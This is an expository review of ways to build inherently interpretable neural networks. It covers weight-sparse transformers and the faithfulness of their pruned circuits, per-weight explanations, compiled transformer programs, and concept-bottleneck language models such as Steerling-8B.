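A designer can decide which inputs each neuron receives instead of making neurons compete. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, sort images into broad categories and give each category its own group of neurons. A neuron in the group for dogs never receives images of cars during training, so it cannot learn a mixture of the two.

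Each layer trains separately, using a variant of Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, which doesn't send error signals back from later layers. Each group learns to be highly active when it receives the sum of two images from the same category, and less active when the two come from different categories. The training uses no sparsity penalty.

In the main experiment, the images first passed through CLIP, an existing model that relates images to text, and a three-layer forward-forward network processed CLIP's output. For each neuron, a language model proposed a concept shared by the 20 images that most activated the neuron. Two language models found the concept in about 83% of those images' captions. But the researchers tested only 430 neurons, selected because their top images were similar, and did not compare them with ordinary neurons or sparse autoencoders. The test therefore shows that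 some neurons respond most strongly to images with a consistent theme, but not how common such neurons are.

The approach also depends on category labels, and it adds a readable network on top of CLIP without changing CLIP's own neurons. Tang and colleagues also trained complete image classifiers with their method, but these were less accurate than those trained in the usual way, scoring 75.8% against 87.9% on a standard test with 10 classes and 49.9% against 65.9% on one with 100.

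## Does removing most connections give neurons clear meanings?

Limiting how many neurons can be active at once doesn't limit how many connections each neuron has. Turner and colleagues found that even mostly readable features can have far too many connections for a person to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried restricting the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models in which almost every weight is exactly zero. For simple tasks they found compact circuits, a few of which a person can follow from input to output. It is less clear how often such circuits describe what the whole model does, or whether the method can work in large models.

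### Why fewer connections might help

If a network stores a feature as a pattern across 50 neurons, a later neuron needs 50 connections to read the whole pattern. It would need only one if the feature had its own neuron. Spreading features across many neurons is therefore harder when connections are scarce.

Removing most connections can also give meanings to the individual numbers in the residual stream, which the OpenAI researchers call residual channels. In an ordinary transformer, these numbers have no special role, because the network would work equally well if the stream were rotated and the weights adjusted to match. In a weight-sparse model, that adjustment would make most of the zero weights nonzero, so the model would no longer be sparse.

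Leo Gao, who led the project, describes another advantage in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. If the neurons and residual channels are themselves the features, they interact only through nonzero weights. A sparse model therefore has few interactions by construction and none of the interference weights found between transcoder features.

Removing most of a network's connections doesn't guarantee that each neuron will have a single meaning. A neuron with just two inputs, one for fur and one for strings, would still respond to both dogs and violins.

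### Training with almost every weight at zero

The models resemble GPT-2 and learned from Python code that GPT-4 models had written. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each table and set the others to zero. A weight could come back if a later step made it large enough. They began with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, usually over the first half of training. The sparsest models ended with about one nonzero weight in 1,000. Each neuron kept at least four connections in each direction, which reduced the risk that it would stop working permanently.

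The researchers also limited activations, but only mildly. At several points in each layer, the model kept the quarter of the activations that were furthest from zero. Some limit helped, but a strict one gave a worse trade-off between performance and simple circuits.

One part of the model remained dense, a table of scores that predicts each token from the one before it. With this table, the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs. The researchers considered it harmless because it is easy to interpret.

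### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model predicts whether a string ends with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it predicts whether a line that began with "for" or "while" continues with "in" or a colon.

To find the circuit for a task, they attached a switch to every node. A node is an MLP neuron, a residual channel at a point where a layer reads or writes it, or one of the numbers that attention uses. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training text. Each switch has the same setting for every prompt and every token. The researchers then trained the switches, leaving the model's weights unchanged, to minimise

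task loss + c × number of nodes left on

where c sets how strongly the procedure favours small circuits. Gradient descent can't adjust something that is simply on or off, so the procedure uses a smooth approximation to decide which way to push each switch.

The researchers measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights between the nodes left after pruning. When they pruned every model to the same task loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When they switched off only the circuit, the model did badly at the task.

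For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models had a better trade-off. More training text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must also close with one. The clearest circuit does this with 12 nodes and nine edges. OpenAI describes four steps:

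1. The opening mark activates one residual channel if it is single and another if it is double.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read these channels. One detects a quotation mark of either type. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention layer near the end of the model copies the type to the current position. Attention compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position, and copies a "value" from the positions that match best. Here the detector provides the key and the type provides the value, so the layer finds the opening mark and copies its type.
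4. The copied value raises the probability of the matching mark.

The query seems to be the same everywhere, and the researchers checked this on the whole training distribution, not just on the task. Fixing the query at a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147.

One channel that the attention layer writes also has a clear meaning on ordinary code. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. It could count as one concept, the type of string, or two concepts that share a channel through opposite signs, as in the toy models of superposition. The researchers acknowledge that they picked this example because it was so clean, and they describe randomly chosen nodes as only "somewhat interpretable".

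Only 41 edges connect the quotation circuit to the rest of the network. By comparison, a single MLP neuron has 4,096 connections in a dense model with a residual stream of 2,048 channels, the width used in most of these experiments. The circuit is therefore close to a structural module, and a person could inspect every connection that crosses its boundary.

### Counting brackets, and fooling the counter

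Another task is to decide whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. The circuit first detects opening brackets. An attention layer then averages this signal over the preceding text and writes the result to a residual channel, where a higher value means deeper nesting. A later attention layer turns the value into a choice between one bracket and two.

An average is a poor substitute for a count because it also depends on the length of the input. In a simplified example, an opening bracket scores 1, every other token scores 0, and the circuit predicts two closing brackets if the average is above 0.15 and one otherwise. Ten tokens with one opening bracket average 0.1, and ten tokens with two average 0.2, so both predictions are right. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens and still has two opening brackets, its average falls to 0.1 and the circuit wrongly predicts one closing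 bracket.

The full model makes this mistake too. When the researchers made a nested list very long, the model closed it with a single bracket, and its errors tracked the activation of the channel that represents depth. The circuit also suggested that stray opening brackets earlier in the text would raise the average. When the researchers added a code comment designed to exploit this, the model put two closing brackets on a flat list. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

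The circuit predicted that the model would give wrong answers on some unusual inputs, and the researchers then found these errors in the unpruned model. This is stronger evidence than the size of the circuit, because the pruning procedure only had to reproduce good answers.

The boundary of this circuit is much less clean. The main description uses six channels, which have 283 edges to the rest of the network. It leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which add 1,217 edges. To simplify the description, the researchers also removed an attention layer that seemed mostly to repeat an earlier layer's computation, and strengthened an earlier signal to compensate. Rescaling can hide superposition, so they checked that a simple function of the earlier signal could replace the later one with little loss of performance.

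For harder tasks, the researchers could only partly explain the model's behaviour. For example, to determine whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string, the model seems to copy the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, another attention layer finds that place and copies the type. This part of the circuit has seven channels and 100 edges to the rest of the network.

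In the more complex circuits, concepts are often spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though less so than in dense models. The researchers suggest that a little superposition among small groups of nodes may be efficient. Alternatively, the models' layers may be too narrow, with thousands of units compared with millions in large sparse autoencoders.

Some nodes also carry information in how active they are. List depth, for instance, can take three values: outside a list, inside one, or inside a nested list. The researchers tested how well circuits worked when each node could take only two values. The results were noisy, but models with more nonzero weights generally did better despite having larger circuits, so having fewer connections doesn't improve every kind of readability.

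### Bridges to ordinary models

A sparse model would be more useful if it could explain a dense one. In a preliminary attempt at this, the researchers trained a sparse model with the same number of layers as an existing dense model, along with a "bridge" at each layer. One part of each bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other part does the reverse.

Training rewards accurate translation of activations and final predictions that match the dense model's. To get these predictions, the researchers run the dense model up to a certain layer, translate its activations and finish the computation with the sparse model. They also do the reverse, starting with the sparse model and finishing with the dense one. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense layers, but they used only those with a single switch between models.

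The researchers tested the bridges on two pairs of four-layer models. In one sparse model, they found a channel for the type of quotation mark. They gave the models a double-quoted string, changed the channel to its value for a single-quoted string, and translated this change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In another test, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line begins with a word such as "if" or "while". This made the dense model more likely to end a "return True" line with a colon, but the effect was weaker.

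These tests show that the dense models contain directions with roughly the expected effect, but not that the dense models compute them in the same way as the sparse ones.

That is hard to establish even with full access to both models. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from dense and sparse transformers trained to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. The dense and sparse circuits sometimes overlapped hardly more than chance would predict when the researchers compared groups of connections, but the overlap was high when they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads. Many heads had tied scores, however, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke the ties at random.

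### Does the full model use the circuits?

In early 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the main result with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third task, predicting whether a sentence ends with a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less than on the other tasks. The circuits again looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that they didn't describe the original models.

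One test used a nonsense task. In the normal version, the model completes a phrase such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". The researcher changed the correct answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male names, a rule that the model had no reason to learn. Pruning still produced a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, with about 30 nodes compared with about ten for the real task. Apparently, pruning can create an ability through the choice of which nodes to remove. The range of choices is vast, since a network with 5,000 nodes has more than 10⁷⁸ possible groups of 30.

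Pruning could also change a node's role. In one pruned circuit, a node detected questions, but in the original model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question. In another case, an attention head in the original model attended back to the person's name. After pruning, it attended equally to every word, and the circuit worked only because the remaining nodes responded strongly to names and weakly to everything else. The pruned circuit therefore doesn't show how the original model finds the name.

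The pruned circuits failed most seriously on new inputs. In a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the pronoun should match the first name, so the answer is "him". In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had different genders. A circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second, but only matching the first name works when both people have the same gender. The original model was right on 81% of same-gender prompts. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, so they can't have captured the rule the model was using.

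Layer normalisation may have been part of the problem. Removing most nodes weakens the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up whatever is left. A few nodes can therefore seem sufficient when the original model needed many. Keeping the normalisation at its original strength produced much larger circuits. These circuits generalised better in one model but worse in a smaller one.

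Unlike OpenAI's method, the replication set switched-off nodes to zero instead of to their averages, because this gave smaller circuits. The researcher later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, but using them gave circuits of about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. The criticism therefore may not apply equally to OpenAI's circuits, and the bracket circuit passed a demanding test. The researcher blamed the pruning procedure and said the results had little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. But the finding that sparse models have much smaller circuits also depends on pruning, so it is less certain without a better procedure.

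A researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested a remedy in reply. Normal pruning tests a circuit with all the other nodes off. Under the proposal, an adversary chooses which of those nodes to leave on, looking for the combination that makes the circuit fail most badly. If a circuit succeeds only because pruning removed a node that pushes towards the wrong answer, the adversary can expose the problem by switching that node back on. It has to use the same combination for a whole batch of prompts, so that it can't exploit random noise in individual ones. Bushnaq and colleagues used a similar adversary to train their parameter decomposition.

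Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had already acknowledged that their test was too weak to establish full faithfulness. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other inputs, rather than with a constant average. It also swaps a relevant node's values between inputs where the explanation gives them the same meaning. Their circuits met the swapping requirement only on some tasks, and in early experiments the replacement requirement was much harder to meet than their own test.

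Ordinary models have the same problem. A circuit that describes how a model works should usually be wrong when the model is wrong, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether circuits meet this standard. One standard task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Circuits from four sources preserved 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. A circuit that researchers had worked out by hand scored 0.956 on a common measure of faithfulness, where 1 is ideal, but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors.

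The circuit with the higher faithfulness score isn't always the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms* (2026) compares 1,680 outputs from four automatic methods on 14 tasks. In some cases, the higher-scoring circuit behaved worse on new examples, even when both circuits were the same size and came from the same method.

### What single connections do

Pruning starts with a task, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) started with single weights and examined when each one matters on ordinary text, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. This avoids the problem of choosing a convenient circuit, although it tests a much narrower kind of explanation.

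The researchers set weights to zero one at a time and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. They showed these tokens, with some surrounding text, to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight should matter. One rule might be "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". The researchers wrote each rule as a small program so they could test it automatically.

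Let L₀ be the normal loss and L_off the loss with the weight removed everywhere. L_in is the loss with the weight active only where the rule applies, and L_out is the loss with it active only where the rule doesn't apply. Then

recovery = (L_off − L_in) / (L_off − L₀)

inverse = (L_off − L_out) / (L_off − L₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. With the weight active only where the rule applies, the loss is 0.0001 above normal, so the recovery is 0.9. With the weight active everywhere else, the loss is 0.0008 above normal, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, which is above the researchers' threshold of 0.75. They rejected any rule that applied to more than half of all tokens, since a rule that applied everywhere would get a perfect score.

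The tests covered OpenAI's sparse model, a sparse and a dense model from the replication, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. They used only nonzero weights sampled from the MLP layers. The strictest test required a weight's average score to be reliably high on ten new text samples.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
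| Replication, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Replication, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract says that 12–31% of the weights in sparse models have a single short description, a range that falls between those in the last two columns. The workshop version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, the same as in the column for one new sample. On the strictest test, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in every model lack a reliable description.

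The two models from the replication give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. On the strictest test, the share of weights with a reliable description was about six times as high in the sparse model. Some of this difference may come from the measurement. A dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so removing one usually has a tiny effect, which is harder to describe and easier to confuse with noise. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the strictest test, but the dense models had hardly any weights with effects that large.

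The rates also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, although sparse models did better with all four language models tested. Some weights probably failed because the rules were too simple. Most rules referred only to the current token or its neighbours, so they couldn't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". The current token also often isn't enough to show whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string. One weight in the quotation circuit scored −0.98 with rules that could use only the current token, and 0.83 with rules that could also use the previous eight tokens.

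Individual weights can reveal structure inside a neuron with a clear label. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and different ones matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. In the replication's sparse model, a neuron for verbs such as "said" and "whispered" has some inputs that activate it on those verbs and others that suppress it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed". The label "detects verbs of speech" is reasonable but leaves out how the neuron distinguishes speech from thought.

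The method identifies when a weight matters, but not what it computes. For example, a weight could matter on every number but have a different effect in a date than in a price. A full explanation would also have to cover how thousands of weights combine.

### Larger models and cheaper methods

OpenAI's sparse models needed 100–1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips process scattered zeros inefficiently. The researchers don't expect sparse models to become as efficient as dense ones, so they consider building a leading model this way infeasible. They also struggled to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge.

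Sheng and Fu trained models with about 416 million weights, of which 25–90% were zero. A model with 75% zeros has roughly 100 million nonzero weights, but the models learned only a narrow set of artificial proofs, and the study was about how to compare circuits, not whether individual neurons had clear meanings. It did find some separation between functions. Some proofs required the model to combine two rules, and the circuits for these contained parts absent from the circuits for the individual rules. Removing those parts from a sparse model reduced its accuracy on combined proofs but largely preserved its accuracy on single rules, which is one half of a double dissociation.

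A model with sparse connections doesn't always need the circuits that researchers extract from it. Yan and colleagues trained a sparse version of GPT-2 Small with 26.8 million nonzero weights and extracted circuits for four tasks. On two of them, removing the circuit barely hurt the model's performance or even improved it. However, only about 68% of this model's weights were zero, far fewer than in OpenAI's sparsest models, and it had no limit on activations. The result may therefore reflect moderate sparsity, or how the researchers chose the circuits, more than it reflects OpenAI's method.

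They also applied their less compute-intensive method, which splits up the weights of a trained model, to a model with 27 billion parameters. It gave circuits with fewer connections than transcoders did, but they replaced only one table of weights, so the rest of the model's computation stayed dense.

Another approach that needs little compute is to make a model's attention sparser after its main training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes extra training that penalises connections between tokens, so that each position in the text draws on fewer others. The resulting circuits used up to four times fewer attention heads and up to about 100 times fewer edges. This makes it easier to trace where information came from, but the weights remain dense, so it doesn't give MLP neurons clearer meanings.

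Gao, Rajaram and colleagues propose training a bridged sparse model only on text that involves an important behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests, rather than trying to cover everything a leading model can do. They also hope to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to look in those models' circuits for patterns that recur in dense models.

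## Can the units be given their meanings in advance?

Training determines what each unit stands for in methods that limit activity or connections. Designers can instead fix the meanings in advance, either by writing the whole computation as a program and converting it into a network, or by choosing a list of concepts and using labelled examples to train one unit for each. Labels also provide some of the outside information that unlabelled data can't supply, by the theorem of Locatello and colleagues.

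### Transformers made from programs

Lindner, Kramár, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a program into transformer weights without any training. The programs use RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed in *Thinking Like Transformers* to match what a transformer's parts can do. For each position in the text, one RASP operation selects a set of positions, and another averages a variable over them. The compiler turns each such pair of operations into an attention head, and turns operations that involve only one position into MLP neurons.

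For example, a short program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It sets a variable to 1 on every "x" and 0 on every other token. An attention head then averages this variable over all positions up to the current one. For the input "x a c x", the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr gives each numerical variable its own dimension in the residual stream, and each categorical variable one dimension per possible value. An engineer therefore knows what every number in the stream means on every input.

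Other programs sort lists or check whether brackets balance. These models prove that a transformer can have fully localised meaning. They also help researchers test interpretability methods, because the correct interpretation of each model is already known.

Lindner and colleagues also used gradient descent to compress the compiled models into fewer dimensions. A compressed sorting model still gave almost perfect answers, but it stored each item's target position as a single number, whereas the original program used one dimension per position. So training that starts from a clean layout can still replace it with another that works about as well.

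Tracr can't produce a general language model because someone has to write the program first, and nobody knows how to write a program that handles ordinary English as well as a trained model does.

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) used training to find the program. They restricted a transformer so that it can be converted exactly into Python code after training. Each attention head reads a few variables and writes its result to a new one, instead of adding it to a shared total. The head uses a table that matches each value of one variable to a single value of another to determine where it attends. To reverse a list of five items, for instance, a head could attend from position 1 to position 5. The MLPs also become lookup tables. During training, the model uses probabilities over the possible table entries, which gradually narrow to single choices.

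The learned programs scored above 98% on six of seven small tasks, such as reversing and sorting short lists, and about 76% on the seventh, ranking symbols by frequency. They also classified sentences and picked out names in news text about as well as small ordinary transformers. The researchers could examine the programs with standard debugging tools.

The code describes the model exactly, but it isn't always easy to understand. Its variables are automatically named after the part of the model that computed them, not after what they mean. For real text, the model sorts the vocabulary into numbered groups, and a reader has to guess what the words in each group have in common. The approach also gets harder as tasks grow, and the programs did worse than ordinary transformers on longer lists with more symbols. A general language model would need to store far more facts and exceptions than a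 few small tables can hold.

### Concept bottlenecks

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen, Tang and colleagues (2020) fixed the meanings of the units in only one layer. One of their networks grades arthritis in knee x-rays. It first predicts a list of features that doctors had recorded, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and then predicts the grade from that list alone. Another network identifies 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

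Training can combine two losses:

total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

The concept loss measures how far each unit's output is from its label, and the task loss measures errors in the final answer. The number λ sets how much the concept labels matter. Engineers can instead train the two halves separately, the first to predict the concepts and the second to predict the answer from the true concept labels.

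A user can correct such a network by hand. A doctor who sees that the network has missed a bone spur can change the value of the bone spur unit, and the network will recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

A strict bottleneck discards anything that isn't on the list. If two species differ only in their song, a list of visible attributes isn't enough to distinguish them. Gao and colleagues describe designs that add a side channel, which carries extra information from the input to the final prediction. One of these, CB-LLM, is a design for language models that uses adversarial training to remove information about the labelled concepts from the side channel, so that the model can't bypass the labelled units.

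### How a labelled unit can carry something else

Even without a side channel, labelled units can carry information beyond their labels. Researchers call this leakage. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a unit for "sports" that also contains hidden information about gender.

To see why training might produce this, suppose the unit's activation is 0.97 for articles about women's teams and 0.90 for articles about men's teams. Both values correctly indicate sport, but a later layer with a large weight on this unit can use the difference to choose between "she" and "he". If the two kinds of article are equally common, the concept loss is only about 0.04 nats higher than if the activation were 0.97 for both. Knowing the gender could reduce the loss on a pronoun by up to 0.69 nats. Unless λ is large, the combined loss is therefore lower with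 the leak.

Setting this unit to zero would remove the information about gender as well as sport. The unit's measured effect on the output would be correct, but its label would be incomplete.

If the second half of the network is trained on true labels, it doesn't learn to rely on such differences, because every label is exactly 0 or 1. The disadvantage is that it also doesn't learn to handle the mistakes the first half will make in use.

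### A list of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, applied the idea to a general language model with 8 billion parameters. This required a much longer list of concepts than Koh and colleagues had used, and labels for more than a trillion tokens of text.

Guide Labs built the list automatically. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model tagged each passage with words or phrases for its subject, purpose and tone. This gave about 14 million different tags, which a clustering algorithm sorted into 80,000 groups. The company discarded the incoherent groups, used a language model to name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 concepts, including about 80 for tone and 38 for references to demographic groups. A smaller model then labelled all 11 billion passages in the training text.

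To check whether the concepts made sense to people, Guide Labs showed volunteers the words most characteristic of each of 100 concepts. The volunteers said the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and found them incoherent in 17%. They rated the automatic names slightly higher than names other volunteers had written (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5), without knowing where each name came from.

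The labels on individual passages are noisier. A language model scored how well the predicted labels fitted passages outside the labelling model's training data, and the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means "moderately present" and 2 means only a weak connection. So even a unit that matched its training labels perfectly would often respond to text only loosely connected to its name.

### The concept layer in Steerling-8B

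The resulting model, Steerling-8B, has a 32-layer transformer that works much like any other, except that it learns to fill in masked tokens within blocks of 64 instead of always predicting the next one. The transformer produces a vector *h* of 4,096 numbers for each position. In an ordinary model, this vector would go straight to the output layer. Steerling-8B first rewrites it as a sum:

h = known + unknown + residual

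Each of the 33,732 labelled concepts has a fixed vector and an activation between 0 and 1. The known part is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its activation. The unknown part is computed the same way from 101,196 unlabelled concepts, which acquire their meanings during training. The residual is whatever remains. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute at any position.

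The output layer gives each token a score, called a logit, by multiplying the vector by that token's weights and adding up the results. This operation is linear, so the logit splits exactly into one share per concept, plus one for the residual. If "sports" would add 4 to the logit for "goal" at an activation of 1, then at an activation of 0.5 its share is 2. By comparison, a sparse autoencoder's features only approximate the activations they are used to explain.

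Four losses shape the model:

- The language-modelling loss rewards it for filling in masked tokens correctly.
- The concept loss compares the labelled concepts' activations with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the model combines the activations on its tokens as 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…, where k₁ is the activation on the first token, and so on. Activations of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.8. One strong activation anywhere in the passage is enough.
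- The reconstruction loss pushes the unknown part to match what is left of *h* after subtracting the true labelled concepts. This should keep the residual small.
- The independence loss penalises correlations between the known and unknown parts, so that they don't both store the same information.

The independence loss detects only linear relationships. For example, if a signal varies symmetrically around zero, it is uncorrelated with its square, even though the signal completely determines the square. Guide Labs replies that the output layer is linear too, so calculating the shares requires only linear independence. That is reasonable for the shares, but the unknown part could still contain information about the labelled concepts.

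To limit leakage, Guide Labs began by giving the output layer the true concept labels instead of the model's own predictions, then reduced this to half the time. In a test on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, stopping the use of true labels entirely during the main training made little difference to performance, but the concepts' vectors matched their names much less well, scoring about 2.6 out of 5 compared with 3.7. Leakage could produce this pattern. For Steerling-8B, the company phased out the true labels only in a shorter second stage, and the vectors still matched their names.

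### Results at 8 billion parameters

The main training used 1.2 trillion tokens. Guide Labs then found that the model was weak at mathematics and code and had lost some general knowledge, which the company blamed partly on masking too many tokens late in training. A second stage, called mid-training, used another 150 billion tokens and repaired much of the damage.

The finished Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation, scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. Guide Labs summarises this as within about 10% of the other models on average. Of the three models that used about twice its computation, Steerling-8B beat two and trailed the third, LLaDA, by about 10 points. It trailed OLMo 2, which used about four times its computation, by almost 16 points. These models also differ in their training text and methods, so the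 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer. To measure that effect, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the layer, and reports a small gap in loss that did not grow with model size.

The company also used the smaller models to predict how interpretable Steerling-8B would be on four measures:

| Measure | Predicted | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting labelled concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
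| Dependence between known and unknown parts (lower is better) | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Share of logits from known and unknown concepts (higher is better) | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Match between a labelled concept's name and the words it promotes, out of 5 (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.77 |

All four improved with more computation in the smaller models, and the predictions were fairly close. This is evidence against the worry that larger models will bypass a concept layer. However, the smaller models with concept layers covered only about a thirtyfold range of computation, and Steerling-8B used almost 250 times as much as the largest of them. The fitted curves explained only 50–73% of the variation between models. The curve for the match between names and words levels off at about 3.9 for models of Steerling-8B's type, although the data are too noisy to rule out a higher limit.

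An earlier version of the design did less well on one point. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) found that larger models had better separation between parts but detected concepts only about as well as smaller ones.

More training didn't consistently make Steerling-8B more interpretable either. During the main run, the share of logits from concepts rose from 0.62 to 0.85, but the match between names and words peaked near 4 in the first third of training and then fell. The error in detecting concepts dropped early and then slowly increased, and the dependence between the known and unknown parts rose sharply in the final third. Guide Labs attributes this sharp rise to the heavy masking and to the model's growing reliance on its own concept predictions. Mid-training, which used a changed independence loss that also covered the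 residual, partly reversed the rise. So the results depend on the details of training as well as its scale.

### What the exact shares explain

The concept layer comes after all 32 transformer layers. It shows which concepts raised or lowered a token's logit, but not how the transformer computed those concepts.

In one of the company's examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model advises against it. The largest contributions to one passage of the answer come from concepts such as "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Retail Speculative Trading". These concepts describe the subject sensibly, but a model that recommended buying the stock might well use them too, so the list doesn't explain why this model advised against it. Similarly, a model could reason from Dallas to Texas to Austin inside its ordinary layers, and the concept layer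 might show only geography and American cities.

Attempts to steer the model also suggest that the earlier layers don't automatically use the concepts the same way the concept layer does. To make the model write about a concept, Guide Labs adds that concept's vector to the transformer's activations at several layers. After the main training, roughly a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the researchers added their vectors. The company says this happened because the model had never encountered such additions, so it trained the model to respond to them during mid-training.

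This raised steering's score from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2, on a measure that combines how clearly the text expresses the concept with how well it reads. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 before mid-training. Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but produced less fluent text.

### The residual and the exact sum

The exactness of the sum is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. Suppose one of the numbers in *h* is 10. If the known concepts contribute 3 and the unknown ones 5, the residual is 2. If the concepts were random vectors that contributed 300 and −50, the residual would be −240 and the sum would still be 10.

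As long as the residual is present, the output layer receives exactly the vector the transformer produced. An engineer who edits a concept has to hold the residual fixed, because recalculating it would cancel the edit. Training encourages the model to use the concepts by keeping the residual small through the reconstruction loss and randomly dropping it at a rate of 10%, later raised to 30%.

In the version that Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo described in December 2025, only the known and unknown parts reached the output layer. The later paper shows why the company kept the residual. When the company trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters without the residual, the loss was much higher throughout. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, stopped at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual and 25% for guessing.

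Removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B did less harm. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports only a small effect on several benchmarks. A model may need the residual while it is learning and rely on it less afterwards. The small effect suggests that the concepts carry most of the information those benchmarks need, and it is better evidence for this than the exact sum. But the test left both kinds of concept in place, so it doesn't show how much the labelled ones contribute.

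### How much do the labelled concepts contribute?

The measure of how much the model uses its concepts has the same limitation. For each token, Guide Labs calculates

contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

where each term is that part's share of the logit, ignoring its sign. If the known part contributes 1, the unknown part 6 and the residual 1, the result is 7/8, or 87.5%. If the known part contributes 6 and the unknown part 1, the result is the same. Steerling-8B's average of 87.6% is therefore compatible with labelled concepts that do most of the work or very little of it. The release announcement's figure of over 84% also combines the two.

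The measure can also look high when the concepts largely cancel each other out. If the known part adds 10 to a logit, the unknown part subtracts 9 and the residual adds 1, the total is 2 and the residual provides half of it. The concepts' measured contribution would still be 19/20, or 95%.

The split matters because someone has to work out afterwards what the unlabelled concepts represent, as with a sparse autoencoder. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) does this by finding the words that each concept promotes most strongly. Some are clear, such as the concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. On a measure of how coherent and distinct each concept is, unlabelled concepts typically scored 0.20–0.30 and labelled ones 0.35–0.45, with a lot of overlap. A language model rated both kinds as similarly clear and useful.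 However, the words that a concept promotes don't show everything that activates it.

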